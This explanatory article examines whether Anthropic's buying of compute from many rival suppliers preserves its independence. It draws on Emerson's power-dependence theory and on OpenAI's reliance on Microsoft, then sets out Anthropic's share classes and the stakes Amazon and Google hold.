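# Does buying computing power from several rival suppliers keep Anthropic independent?

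## Anthropic's computing suppliers and what independence means

Anthropic is an American company that develops AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it describes itself as devoted to AI safety. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a November version of the prospectus (or S-1) it filed to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

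Anthropic also sells frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence, in competition with OpenAI, Google and others. It treats safety and sales as parts of one project. When it expanded its order for Google's chips in October 2025, it said publicly that the extra capacity would serve its growing number of customers and support testing and alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend.

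Anthropic depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electric power that train and run AI models. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes the tension between using limited capacity to serve current customers and using it to train the next model. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers.

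A rough calculation shows why Anthropic does not build all the data centers it needs. The industry measures data centers by the power they draw, and estimates in Newsio's *Google and Anthropic announce cloud deal worth tens of billions of dollars* (2025) put the cost of one gigawatt at about $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, from May 2026, lists agreements for up to five gigawatts with Amazon and another five with Google and Broadcom. At that price, the full ten gigawatts would cost about $500 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, found that only two companies outside banking held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. But the $131 billion that Mowshowitz (2026) counts on hand in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* would pay for only two or three gigawatts.

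Money is also only part of the problem, because grid connections, land and power contracts take years to assemble. Former bitcoin miners already have these, which is why they keep appearing in Anthropic's supply chain, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026). Anthropic therefore rents capacity. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, far less than the value of the leases it had signed, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

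### The suppliers, 2023 to 2026

Most of the computing runs on three families of chip: GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. GPUs are general-purpose AI chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, though AMD makes them too. TPUs are Google's in-house design, and Trainium is Amazon's. Multi-cloud sourcing means buying compute from several competing providers instead of one.

Anthropic's first two computing suppliers were Amazon and Google. Amazon first invested in 2023 (Fortune, 2026), and Constellation Research's *Anthropic to use Google Cloud TPUs as it diversifies capacity* dates the Google Cloud partnership to the same year. Amazon was the main supplier for a while. In November 2024 Anthropic named Amazon's cloud division, AWS, its primary training partner and committed to using Amazon's Trainium chips for its largest models, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory*. Anthropic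 added nearly all its other suppliers after October 2025.

| From | Supplier | What it provides | Owns Anthropic shares | Sells Claude | Builds rival models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Amazon | Cloud capacity, Trainium chips | Yes | Yes (Bedrock) | Yes |
| 2023 | Google | Cloud capacity, TPUs | Yes | Yes (Vertex AI) | Yes (Gemini) |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | Cloud capacity on Nvidia GPUs | Yes | Yes (Foundry) | Yes, and part-owns OpenAI |
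| November 2025 | Nvidia | GPUs, through other suppliers' data centers | Yes | – | Invests in OpenAI and xAI |
| April 2026 | Broadcom | TPU capacity with Google, from 2027 | – (offers financing) | – | – |
| April 2026 | CoreWeave | Rented GPUs | – | – | – |
| May 2026 | SpaceX, owner of xAI | Nvidia GPUs at its Colossus 1 site | – | – | Yes (Grok) |
| July 2026 | AMD | GPUs, from 2027 | Has committed to invest | – | – |
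| August 2026 (reported) | Volta | Nvidia GPUs, first site in Norway | – | – | – |
| August 2026 (reported) | Lambda | Nvidia GPUs in Texas | – | – | – |
| September 2026 | "Anthropic Direct" | Dedicated data centers that partners secure and Anthropic leases | – | – | – |

A dash means that the announcements and press reports name no such tie. Most rows are based on the companies' own statements, such as Anthropic's about its April 2026 agreement with Amazon and AMD's about its own agreement. The Microsoft and Nvidia rows come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic signs $30 billion deal with Amazon to deploy Claude on AWS*, which is about Microsoft's cloud, although the headline names Amazon's. The Volta and Lambda rows are less certain. Volta mentioned only an unnamed AI lab, and The Paypers reports that anonymous sources identified it to Bloomberg as Anthropic. Neither Lambda nor Anthropic had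 announced their deal when The Next Web wrote about it.

The label "Own data centers" in the last row overstates Anthropic's ownership. In a related venture that Macquarie (2026) announced in August, Macquarie's funds and GIC, the manager of Singapore's foreign reserves, will own the buildings and Anthropic will be the anchor tenant. Anthropic gains a landlord that does not build competing models.

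Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have an entry in every column of the table. They supply Anthropic, own part of it, compete with it and sell its product through their cloud marketplaces (online stores where businesses buy software and the cloud provider takes a fee). Nvidia's role is harder to spot because five of the other rows also involve its chips.

### Why many suppliers might mean freedom

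The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out the theory behind this kind of buying in a 1962 article, *Power-Dependence Relations*. Power, in Emerson's account, belongs to a relationship and is the other side of dependence: B has power over A exactly as far as A depends on B. A's dependence on B rises with how much A values what B supplies, and it falls with how easily A can get the same thing elsewhere. Writing P for power and D for dependence,

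P(B over A) = D(A on B).

Anthropic can do little about the first factor, because a company that trains frontier models will value compute highly as long as it trains them. Each additional supplier should shift the second factor in Anthropic's favor. Emerson listed new ties of this sort among the ways a weaker party can balance an unequal relationship.

He also insisted that dependence runs in both directions, which strengthens the case for diversification. Amazon wants large customers for Trainium, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited Anthropic's ten-year commitment as a sign of the two companies' progress on the chips. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on Amazon's cloud. If Amazon withheld capacity from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft would gladly take Anthropic's spending and some of those customers. The rivalry between suppliers matters because five suppliers acting together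 would have the same hold over Anthropic as one.

The SpaceX lease suggests that commercial interest can lead even a hostile competitor with spare chips to supply Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Elon Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", but by May he was leasing Anthropic an entire data center. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes a post in which he gave two reasons: nobody at Anthropic had "set off my evil detector", and his own company had already moved its training to a newer site. The post also supports a gloomier reading, since the lease apparently also depended on Musk's opinion of Anthropic's character.

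Anthropic holds the pro-diversification view, although it gives different reasons to different audiences. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave customers engineering reasons, writing that three families of chip let it match each workload to the chip that suits it best and give customers with critical work "greater resilience". Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said much the same when the AMD deal became public in July. In its October 2025 announcement, Anthropic also gave a diplomatic reason, maintaining "strong partnerships across the industry".

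Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's prospectus describes software that assigns work to different chips across its various clouds. The software took years to build, keeps costs down and reduces dependence on any one supplier. Anthropic Direct is also meant to reduce Anthropic's dependence on companies that compete with it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* describes using several suppliers as both insurance and leverage, because a lab that can move its work is "less beholden to any one of them on price or priority". Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, compares the buying to a hedging strategy. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* makes the strongest claim, that Anthropic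 has already "decoupled" its model development from any single bottleneck in the supply chain.

That last claim probably goes too far. Anthropic was using all three chip families in April 2026 when it admitted that growth was hurting Claude's reliability at peak hours. When the SpaceX capacity arrived in May, Anthropic doubled one of the main usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool. If one more data center allowed such a large increase, Anthropic would presumably have had to tighten its limits after losing one.

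### Why many contracts might mean the opposite

In Emerson's account, A's dependence on a supplier is determined by how readily A could get the same thing elsewhere, and the number of contracts A has signed is a poor measure of that. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* presents the deals as a scramble to meet unexpected demand. On that reading, Anthropic has many suppliers because it needs all of them at once. It would survive losing any one of them, which is an improvement over having a single supplier, but it could not quickly replace the lost computing power.

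Critics argue that each contract gives another party claims on Anthropic or a hold over it. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its big cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and may learn enough about its business to inform their own competitive plans. Some suppliers also finance Anthropic and set terms for doing so. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Having ten such relationships dilutes each party's influence, but it also gives Anthropic ten sets of expectations to meet. The suppliers agree on little else, but they all want Anthropic to keep buying.

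The other part is the total Anthropic has promised to spend, which estimates put at roughly $540 billion to $800 billion, depending on what the analyst counts. Anthropic owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. This weakens the benefit of having alternatives, because moving work away from a supplier saves nothing if the bill stays the same. Anthropic also has to grow quickly to meet the commitments. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", it wrote in the passage that Kahn quotes. But many of its customers pay by use and can leave with little or no notice.

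Williams estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Press reports put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Even $200 billion, the lowest reading of "hundreds of billions", would be about three times that. Revenue grew 45 percent in that quarter, which would be extraordinary for almost any other company but was well below the previous quarter's growth.

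More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). If the company stopped releasing models for half a year, it would not lose all its customers, but they would be choosing between its aging models and its competitors' new ones while Anthropic still had to pay its suppliers.

Kahn and Williams make the financial half of this case, and Azhar leaves open whether Anthropic can grow fast enough to pay for the compute it has promised to buy. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as someone worried about catastrophe, comes closer to the safety half. He reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI before its rivals do. He does not present the compute contracts as the cause, and competition alone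 could make Anthropic just as reluctant to slow down. He also points out that Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026 and has spent very little of the money it raised, so the squeeze the critics describe was not happening in 2026, though it could in later years.

A separate criticism is that the suppliers are less diverse than they appear. Writing about the Lambda deal, The Next Web observed that most of the newer suppliers install Nvidia chips in buildings that Nvidia helped to secure. A buyer that moves from Volta to Lambda therefore still uses Nvidia chips. This criticism applies less to Amazon and Google, whose own chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's. It is not a coincidence that these two suppliers also have the most other ties to Anthropic.

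### Four tests of independence

"Independence" covers several different things in this dispute, and the two sides often mean different ones. Four tests separate them.

The test for formal control is whether a supplier has the legal power, through votes, board seats or contractual vetoes, to decide what Anthropic does. Anthropic would pass if its business partners held only Class N shares, which carry economic rights but generally no vote, and a body without a financial stake chose most of the directors. The cover of its prospectus describes broadly this arrangement, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust as that body. Anthropic would fail if, for example, Amazon could appoint a director who had to approve the annual budget.

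The ability to switch supplier depends on time and cost as well as technical skill. If Google raised its prices and Anthropic moved a large share of customer requests onto Amazon's Trainium chips within a week, that would count as being able to switch. Anthropic would not be able to switch if a training run worked on only one family of chip and the market had no spare capacity for a year, however many other suppliers it had under contract.

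Freedom to act against a supplier's interests means being free to compete with the supplier, criticize it publicly and take political positions it opposes. Anthropic passes this test when it releases a model that outsells Google's and Google keeps supplying it with TPUs. It would fail if it had evidence that a supplier's AI product was dangerous but kept quiet because that supplier was about to decide who got next year's chips. Self-censorship like this is hard to detect from outside because it leaves no public record, so an absence of open quarrels is weak evidence either way.

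Anthropic has the freedom to slow down if it can delay training or releasing a model for safety reasons and still meet its obligations. It would pass this test if it delayed a major training run by several months, paid for the idle chips out of its reserves, and gave no financier new rights over it. It would fail if it released a model with the safety work unfinished because it needed the sales to make that quarter's payments. This could happen without any supplier wanting it or knowing about it, because the pressure comes from all the contracts combined, and no single counterparty could remove it by easing its own terms.

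A company can pass some of these tests and fail others, and adding suppliers can help with some while making others harder to pass. It should help most with switching, and a company that can switch is freer to offend any particular supplier. It does little for formal control, which depends on the terms of the company's shares and contracts. If every new supplier demands a long commitment, it makes slowing down harder. Anthropic could have no supplier on its board, run Claude on four kinds of chip, criticize whomever it liked, and still be unable to afford a six-month pause. A company with one supplier and a contract it could cancel at will could stop at any time, but it would have no other supplier to turn to when it wanted to start again.

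## OpenAI and Microsoft: relying on one supplier

OpenAI is the closest comparison to Anthropic because it has relied on a single supplier. For about five years it got almost all its compute from Microsoft, which was also its largest investor, and it then spread its orders across several suppliers. If relying on one supplier makes a developer less independent, OpenAI should have become more independent after the change.

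When OpenAI was small, it changed suppliers easily. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, many from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. They show that in 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud and got $50 million of computing for a $10 million commitment. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, disliked Amazon's terms and moved the work to Microsoft. A year later Microsoft turned down a request for 10,000 servers to train a system that played the video game Dota 2, so OpenAI went to Google. By January 2018 Microsoft was worried about losing OpenAI, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned colleagues that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". The newest exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's case.

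OpenAI gave up this freedom in 2019, when its research had become much more expensive. OpenAI (2019) wrote that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power" and that it would rather license some of its technology to Microsoft than become a product company.

### The agreements, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing power through its cloud, Azure. The main terms come from the two companies' announcements and from *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, which spent 15 months investigating whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. In the table, the API is the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can master more fields than any one human.

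| Date | Money | Where OpenAI could get compute | Microsoft's rights to technology and revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | Azure only | Commercial license; preferred partner for selling the technology |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion more | Azure only | OpenAI gains some right to sell its technology itself |
| January 2023 | $10 billion more | Azure only, for research, products and API | Exclusive license with exceptions, including AGI; each company shares revenue with the other |
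| January 2025 | New Azure order, size undisclosed | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity; API stays on Azure | Unchanged |
| October 2025 | OpenAI orders $250 billion more of Azure; Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI | Any supplier; API stays on Azure | License runs to 2032 and covers AGI; revenue sharing lasts until experts verify AGI |
| April 2026 | Microsoft remains a major shareholder | Any supplier, for everything | License no longer exclusive; only OpenAI still pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

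Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI gained it a cloud customer and a veto over major company decisions. Microsoft (2019) announced that OpenAI would move its services onto Azure. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in the court files, "Major Decisions" such as restructuring, merging or dissolving the company needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it could block these decisions. It would have had this veto even if OpenAI had bought its computing elsewhere, because the veto came from Microsoft's share of the investment.

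Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is hard to separate from the computing power it supplies. Much of the $10 billion it invested took the form of cloud computing instead of cash, according to Goldman (2024) in *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company also gave OpenAI reduced prices in the early years (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI had capped investors' returns, and in 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected Azure sales to bring in far more than the investment itself if OpenAI succeeded.

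OpenAI (2023) confirmed that Azure would remain the exclusive provider for all its work. Microsoft (2025) first loosened this arrangement significantly two years later, when it announced a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft its orders for new capacity first, but could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. This made Stargate possible, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centers.

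In October 2025 OpenAI converted its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's. In the accompanying agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power (Microsoft, 2025). Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

Amazon later announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In April, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new OpenAI products still normally appear on Azure first.

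### The November 2023 board crisis

A nonprofit's board governed OpenAI in 2023. On Friday, November 17, it fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board and received less than an hour's notice before the public announcement.

By the next evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary for Altman's team. Microsoft announced on Sunday that it had hired him, and on Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On Tuesday morning Microsoft, which had estimated that absorbing the team would cost about $25 billion, confirmed that it would hire anyone who wanted to come. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that new directors would replace most of the board.

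Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the offer "changed the calculus for us" because it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella told the court that he wanted to stop the staff from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band", he said (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Both witnesses had reputations to defend, but their accounts of the offer's effect are compatible.

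Microsoft also had a say in who joined the new board. Altman consulted Nadella about candidates, and Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, Nadella said both had ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI. He added that Altman's side had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

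After reading internal documents from both companies, the CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events. It found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff had themselves put heavy pressure on the board. It also found that Microsoft's part in choosing the directors was not decisive.

Microsoft had no votes on OpenAI's board, but it helped to reverse the board's most important decision, the firing of Sam Altman. OpenAI would have looked safe on a narrow test of formal control, since the nonprofit could legally hire and fire whomever it chose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could run into the same problem if a supplier offered jobs to most of Anthropic's staff.

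It is much less clear that Microsoft had this influence because it sold OpenAI compute. Neither the CMA's published account nor the reported testimony mentions a threat to withhold servers. Microsoft offered the staff jobs, which any company with $25 billion to spend could have done. Being OpenAI's supplier probably made the offer more attractive, because Microsoft owned the data centers where OpenAI trained its models and had a license to the models, so the staff could have resumed their work instead of starting again. This is an inference, although Nadella encouraged it. He had said in a podcast interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", and he explained in court that he meant the technology would not disappear if OpenAI collapsed.

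Having more suppliers might not have protected the board. If OpenAI had rented half its servers from Amazon, Microsoft could still have made its offer to the departing staff, and Amazon might have made a competing one. A narrower license would have helped more, because a supplier without rights to the models would have had less to offer the staff.

### The shortage of servers

The other episode relates more directly to compute. In early 2023 Altman texted Nadella that OpenAI was "so out of capacity" that its users were having a bad experience. ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users, and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

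Relations worsened after the board crisis. Microsoft reconsidered its commitment while OpenAI was asking for more money and computing power, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, a summary of press reporting. In June 2024 Microsoft made an exception to its exclusivity so OpenAI could sign a $10 billion deal with Oracle. That autumn OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told some shareholders that Microsoft had not supplied computing power fast enough, according to a report in The Information quoted by Siegler. Altman worried that the delays would let xAI get ahead, The Decoder reported. Friar and Altman also told employees that OpenAI would take a greater role in lining up its own data centers and chips, according to The Information.

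The Information relied on unnamed people who had heard these remarks. The CMA had better access, and it found that controlling OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure". It also found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA removed most of the details from the published decision at the companies' request, so outsiders cannot judge how much pressure Microsoft applied.

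Some of the evidence also came from OpenAI, which had changed its position. It first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence it. In September and October 2024, while the two companies were renegotiating the compute terms, it gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI had a motive to stress its independence at first and Microsoft's pressure during the renegotiation.

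A more sympathetic explanation is that Microsoft may have been slow because it had little capacity to spare. Testifying about the decision to invest in OpenAI, Nadella said Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce capacity from its own AI teams. It was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", he said. He is not reported to have given this as the reason for the later shortage, and it would apply only if capacity was still that tight in 2024.

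Whichever explanation of Microsoft's motives is right, OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to buy from Oracle. A developer that may buy from only one company runs short whenever that company does. OpenAI's experience is the best evidence for buying from several cloud providers, even if Microsoft meant no harm.

### Where Microsoft's leverage came from

The case supports buying from several suppliers only to the extent that Microsoft's power came from being OpenAI's exclusive supplier. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main funder, held a veto over its structure and had rights to its technology. Buying from other cloud providers does not automatically change any of this.

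The CMA's conclusion favors the explanation based on exclusivity. Microsoft admitted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but the CMA decided that Microsoft could not determine that policy, "particularly in light of recent developments" that made OpenAI less reliant on it for compute. The CMA had access to the internal documents, and it treated additional suppliers as a reason to think that Microsoft had less power. The change was only partial, since the API still had to run on Azure, and the CMA thought that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

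Some of the pressure on OpenAI came from Microsoft's investment. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that the company's most-cited goal in 2022 was to reach $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott considered the target necessary to justify the next investment, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. A developer that must hit a sales target to get its next round of funding cannot easily slow down by holding back a product. OpenAI would have faced the same demand if it had used three cloud suppliers but still relied on one large investor. The CMA considered that OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion, mostly from other investors, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks.

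The 2025 restructuring suggests that Microsoft's veto did not depend on being OpenAI's exclusive supplier. OpenAI could already buy computing power elsewhere, subject to Microsoft's right of first refusal, and Stargate was under way. Yet OpenAI still needed Microsoft's approval to convert to a public benefit corporation, and a financing round led by SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that his company had "zero voting rights" in OpenAI but that its approval rights did cover the conversion.

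Microsoft got a longer license and the $250 billion Azure order from the negotiation. None of the reported documents describe these as given in exchange for its consent, though they may have been. OpenAI needed the computing anyway, and Microsoft made concessions too. Still, Microsoft's veto lasted most of a year longer than its exclusivity, and OpenAI could not have removed it by signing contracts with other clouds.

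Microsoft's rights to the technology also seem to have sometimes limited what OpenAI could do against Microsoft's interests. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the published decision does not say why. But OpenAI made a deal with Apple, which Microsoft seems to have accepted, and launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed directly at its own business customers.

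OpenAI's history is good evidence that exclusivity weakens a developer's ability to switch suppliers. It is weaker evidence that adding suppliers protects a developer in other ways, because two of Microsoft's strongest sources of power over OpenAI came from what it owned and had licensed rather than from being the only supplier. The comparison with Anthropic depends heavily on what Amazon and Google received for their investments.

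### The commitments that followed

OpenAI's later history also provides some of the best evidence for the other side of the dispute. Once OpenAI could buy from anyone, it ordered on a scale that no single supplier had offered. It has budgeted $450 billion for servers through 2030 and plans to spend more of that with Microsoft's rivals, chiefly Oracle, than with Microsoft, an OpenAI employee told The Information. By October 2025, its total infrastructure commitments had reached $1.4 trillion, and it hoped eventually to add $1 trillion of capacity a year, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025).

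OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, so the $1.4 trillion equaled about 70 years of sales at that level. The comparison is crude, because the payments are spread over many years and OpenAI's revenue had grown about tenfold since 2023. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, now needs to keep growing quickly.

Axios observes that OpenAI's plans far exceeded what Microsoft would want on its own balance sheet. This suggests that exclusivity had limited OpenAI's expansion to what one cautious supplier would build. That limit rose once Oracle, Amazon and SoftBank were also willing to build. Diversification let OpenAI turn more of the ambitions it already had into contracts, although one of the biggest orders, $250 billion for Azure, went to its existing supplier. Friar has described the benefits of having several providers as "resilience and, critically, compute certainty", which a company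 wants if it plans to keep expanding.

OpenAI also remained a large customer of Microsoft's. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026), and at the end of that period OpenAI still owed it $6 billion in unpaid bills. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) put the revenue from a single quarter at $10 billion, nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue.

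A supplier that earns this much from one customer has good reason not to cut it off, so in Emerson's terms the dependence has become more mutual. The supplier also has good reason to want the customer to keep spending. Under exclusivity, Microsoft was the main supplier that stood to lose money if OpenAI slowed down, but now Oracle and Amazon do too.

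## Amazon and Google as shareholders: the votes and rights they hold

Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, but neither has an ordinary vote on who runs it. Microsoft got more rights from OpenAI in 2019, including a veto over any restructuring. In terms of formal control, Anthropic is therefore fairly clearly independent of Amazon and Google. But OpenAI's board crisis showed that a supplier can have influence without votes.

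### Who votes and who elects the board

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October version of its prospectus, describes five classes of common stock. Only Class A shares carry both the right to a share of the profits and the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
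| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote decides ordinary shareholder resolutions and elects the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders' single Class F share alone carries a majority of that vote, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. Anthropic warns that investors who buy Class A stock will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Trust and the founders together elect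 every director (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so no supplier can elect one.

Giving Amazon ordinary voting shares would therefore change little at present, because the founders would outvote it whenever they agreed. Holding Class N shares instead would matter more if the founders stopped agreeing or left. Lichtenberg explains that when most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. In either case Class A holders would decide, and a supplier whose voting stock made up 14 percent of the company would be among the most powerful of them. Amazon and Google would have no say because they hold Class N shares.

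Amazon and Google generally cannot gain votes by converting their Class N shares, which become voting Class A shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Class N holders can vote where the law requires it, but this exception is narrow. Delaware law, for example, lets a class of shares vote on a charter amendment that would worsen that class's own rights. Amazon and Google probably hold enough Class N to block such an amendment, which would protect their investment but not let them direct the company.

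Suppliers have no formal role in the Trust either. It has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and one was vacant at the time of the listing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

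Anthropic had kept its largest suppliers off its board long before it went public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the charter in force in early October, under which ordinary shareholders elected two directors, holders of voting preferred stock one, and the Trust four. Amazon's preferred stock had no votes. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings, according to *anthropic follow the money*, an online compilation about Anthropic's investors. The main change at the listing favored the founders, who had asked shareholders to approve their special class of shares, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

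### The stakes before and after the listing

Until the prospectus appeared, outsiders had to estimate Amazon's percentage stake in Anthropic. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) gives estimates in the mid-to-high teens. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in installments from 2023, then another $5 billion in 2026, and had promised up to $20 billion more. In April 2026 it valued its holding at $74 billion. More than half of that was in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). Court documents showed that Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic and that its contract capped its stake at 15 percent.

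In November Anthropic published projections for the period after the listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that the projections assumed a price of $74 a share and a private sale of $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering. Google would buy about $10 billion of the stock sold privately, or 135,135,135 shares.

Anthropic listed on November 19 at a higher price, $83 a share, and raised $81.3 billion from the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports final figures of 14.6 percent for Amazon and 13.4 percent for Google, taken from the final prospectus. These were calculated before the underwriters took up their option on extra shares, which lowers both slightly. The figures differ slightly from the projection because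 Anthropic sold about 980 million shares to the public instead of the planned 825 million, and because Google's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares at the higher price instead of 135 million.

CBS News valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion when its shares briefly reached $114.99. That implies a value of at least $1.4 trillion at the offer price, which would make Amazon's and Google's stakes worth roughly $200 billion each. The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and the next day at $88.91.

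Google's contract with Anthropic also provided that, if the purchase took Google over its ownership threshold, Google would receive fewer shares and lend the rest of the money through a "rollover note". EconoTimes does not give the threshold, but it is presumably the 15 percent cap that Nolan describes. Google owns 13.4 percent, so it could buy about $23 billion more stock at the offer price before reaching that cap. The cap does not limit how much money Google can put in, and a company that is both a large lender and a large shareholder has more ways to apply pressure than its ownership percentage suggests.

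The buyers of the private stock, which was all Class N, were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, the memory maker Micron, and an arm of TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips. Amazon bought none of it. Its stake comes from earlier investments, including notes that became shares at the listing.

The private sale also reduced some of the suppliers' leverage. Google had already agreed to provide another $20 billion on certain conditions, and its purchase counted toward that sum, leaving $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and it paid $2.5 billion of that at the closing. Zinner calculates that the two purchases gave Anthropic $12.5 billion in cash that it would otherwise have had to meet conditions to receive. Google gained more nonvoting shares but gave up a means of influence that was probably worth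 more to it.

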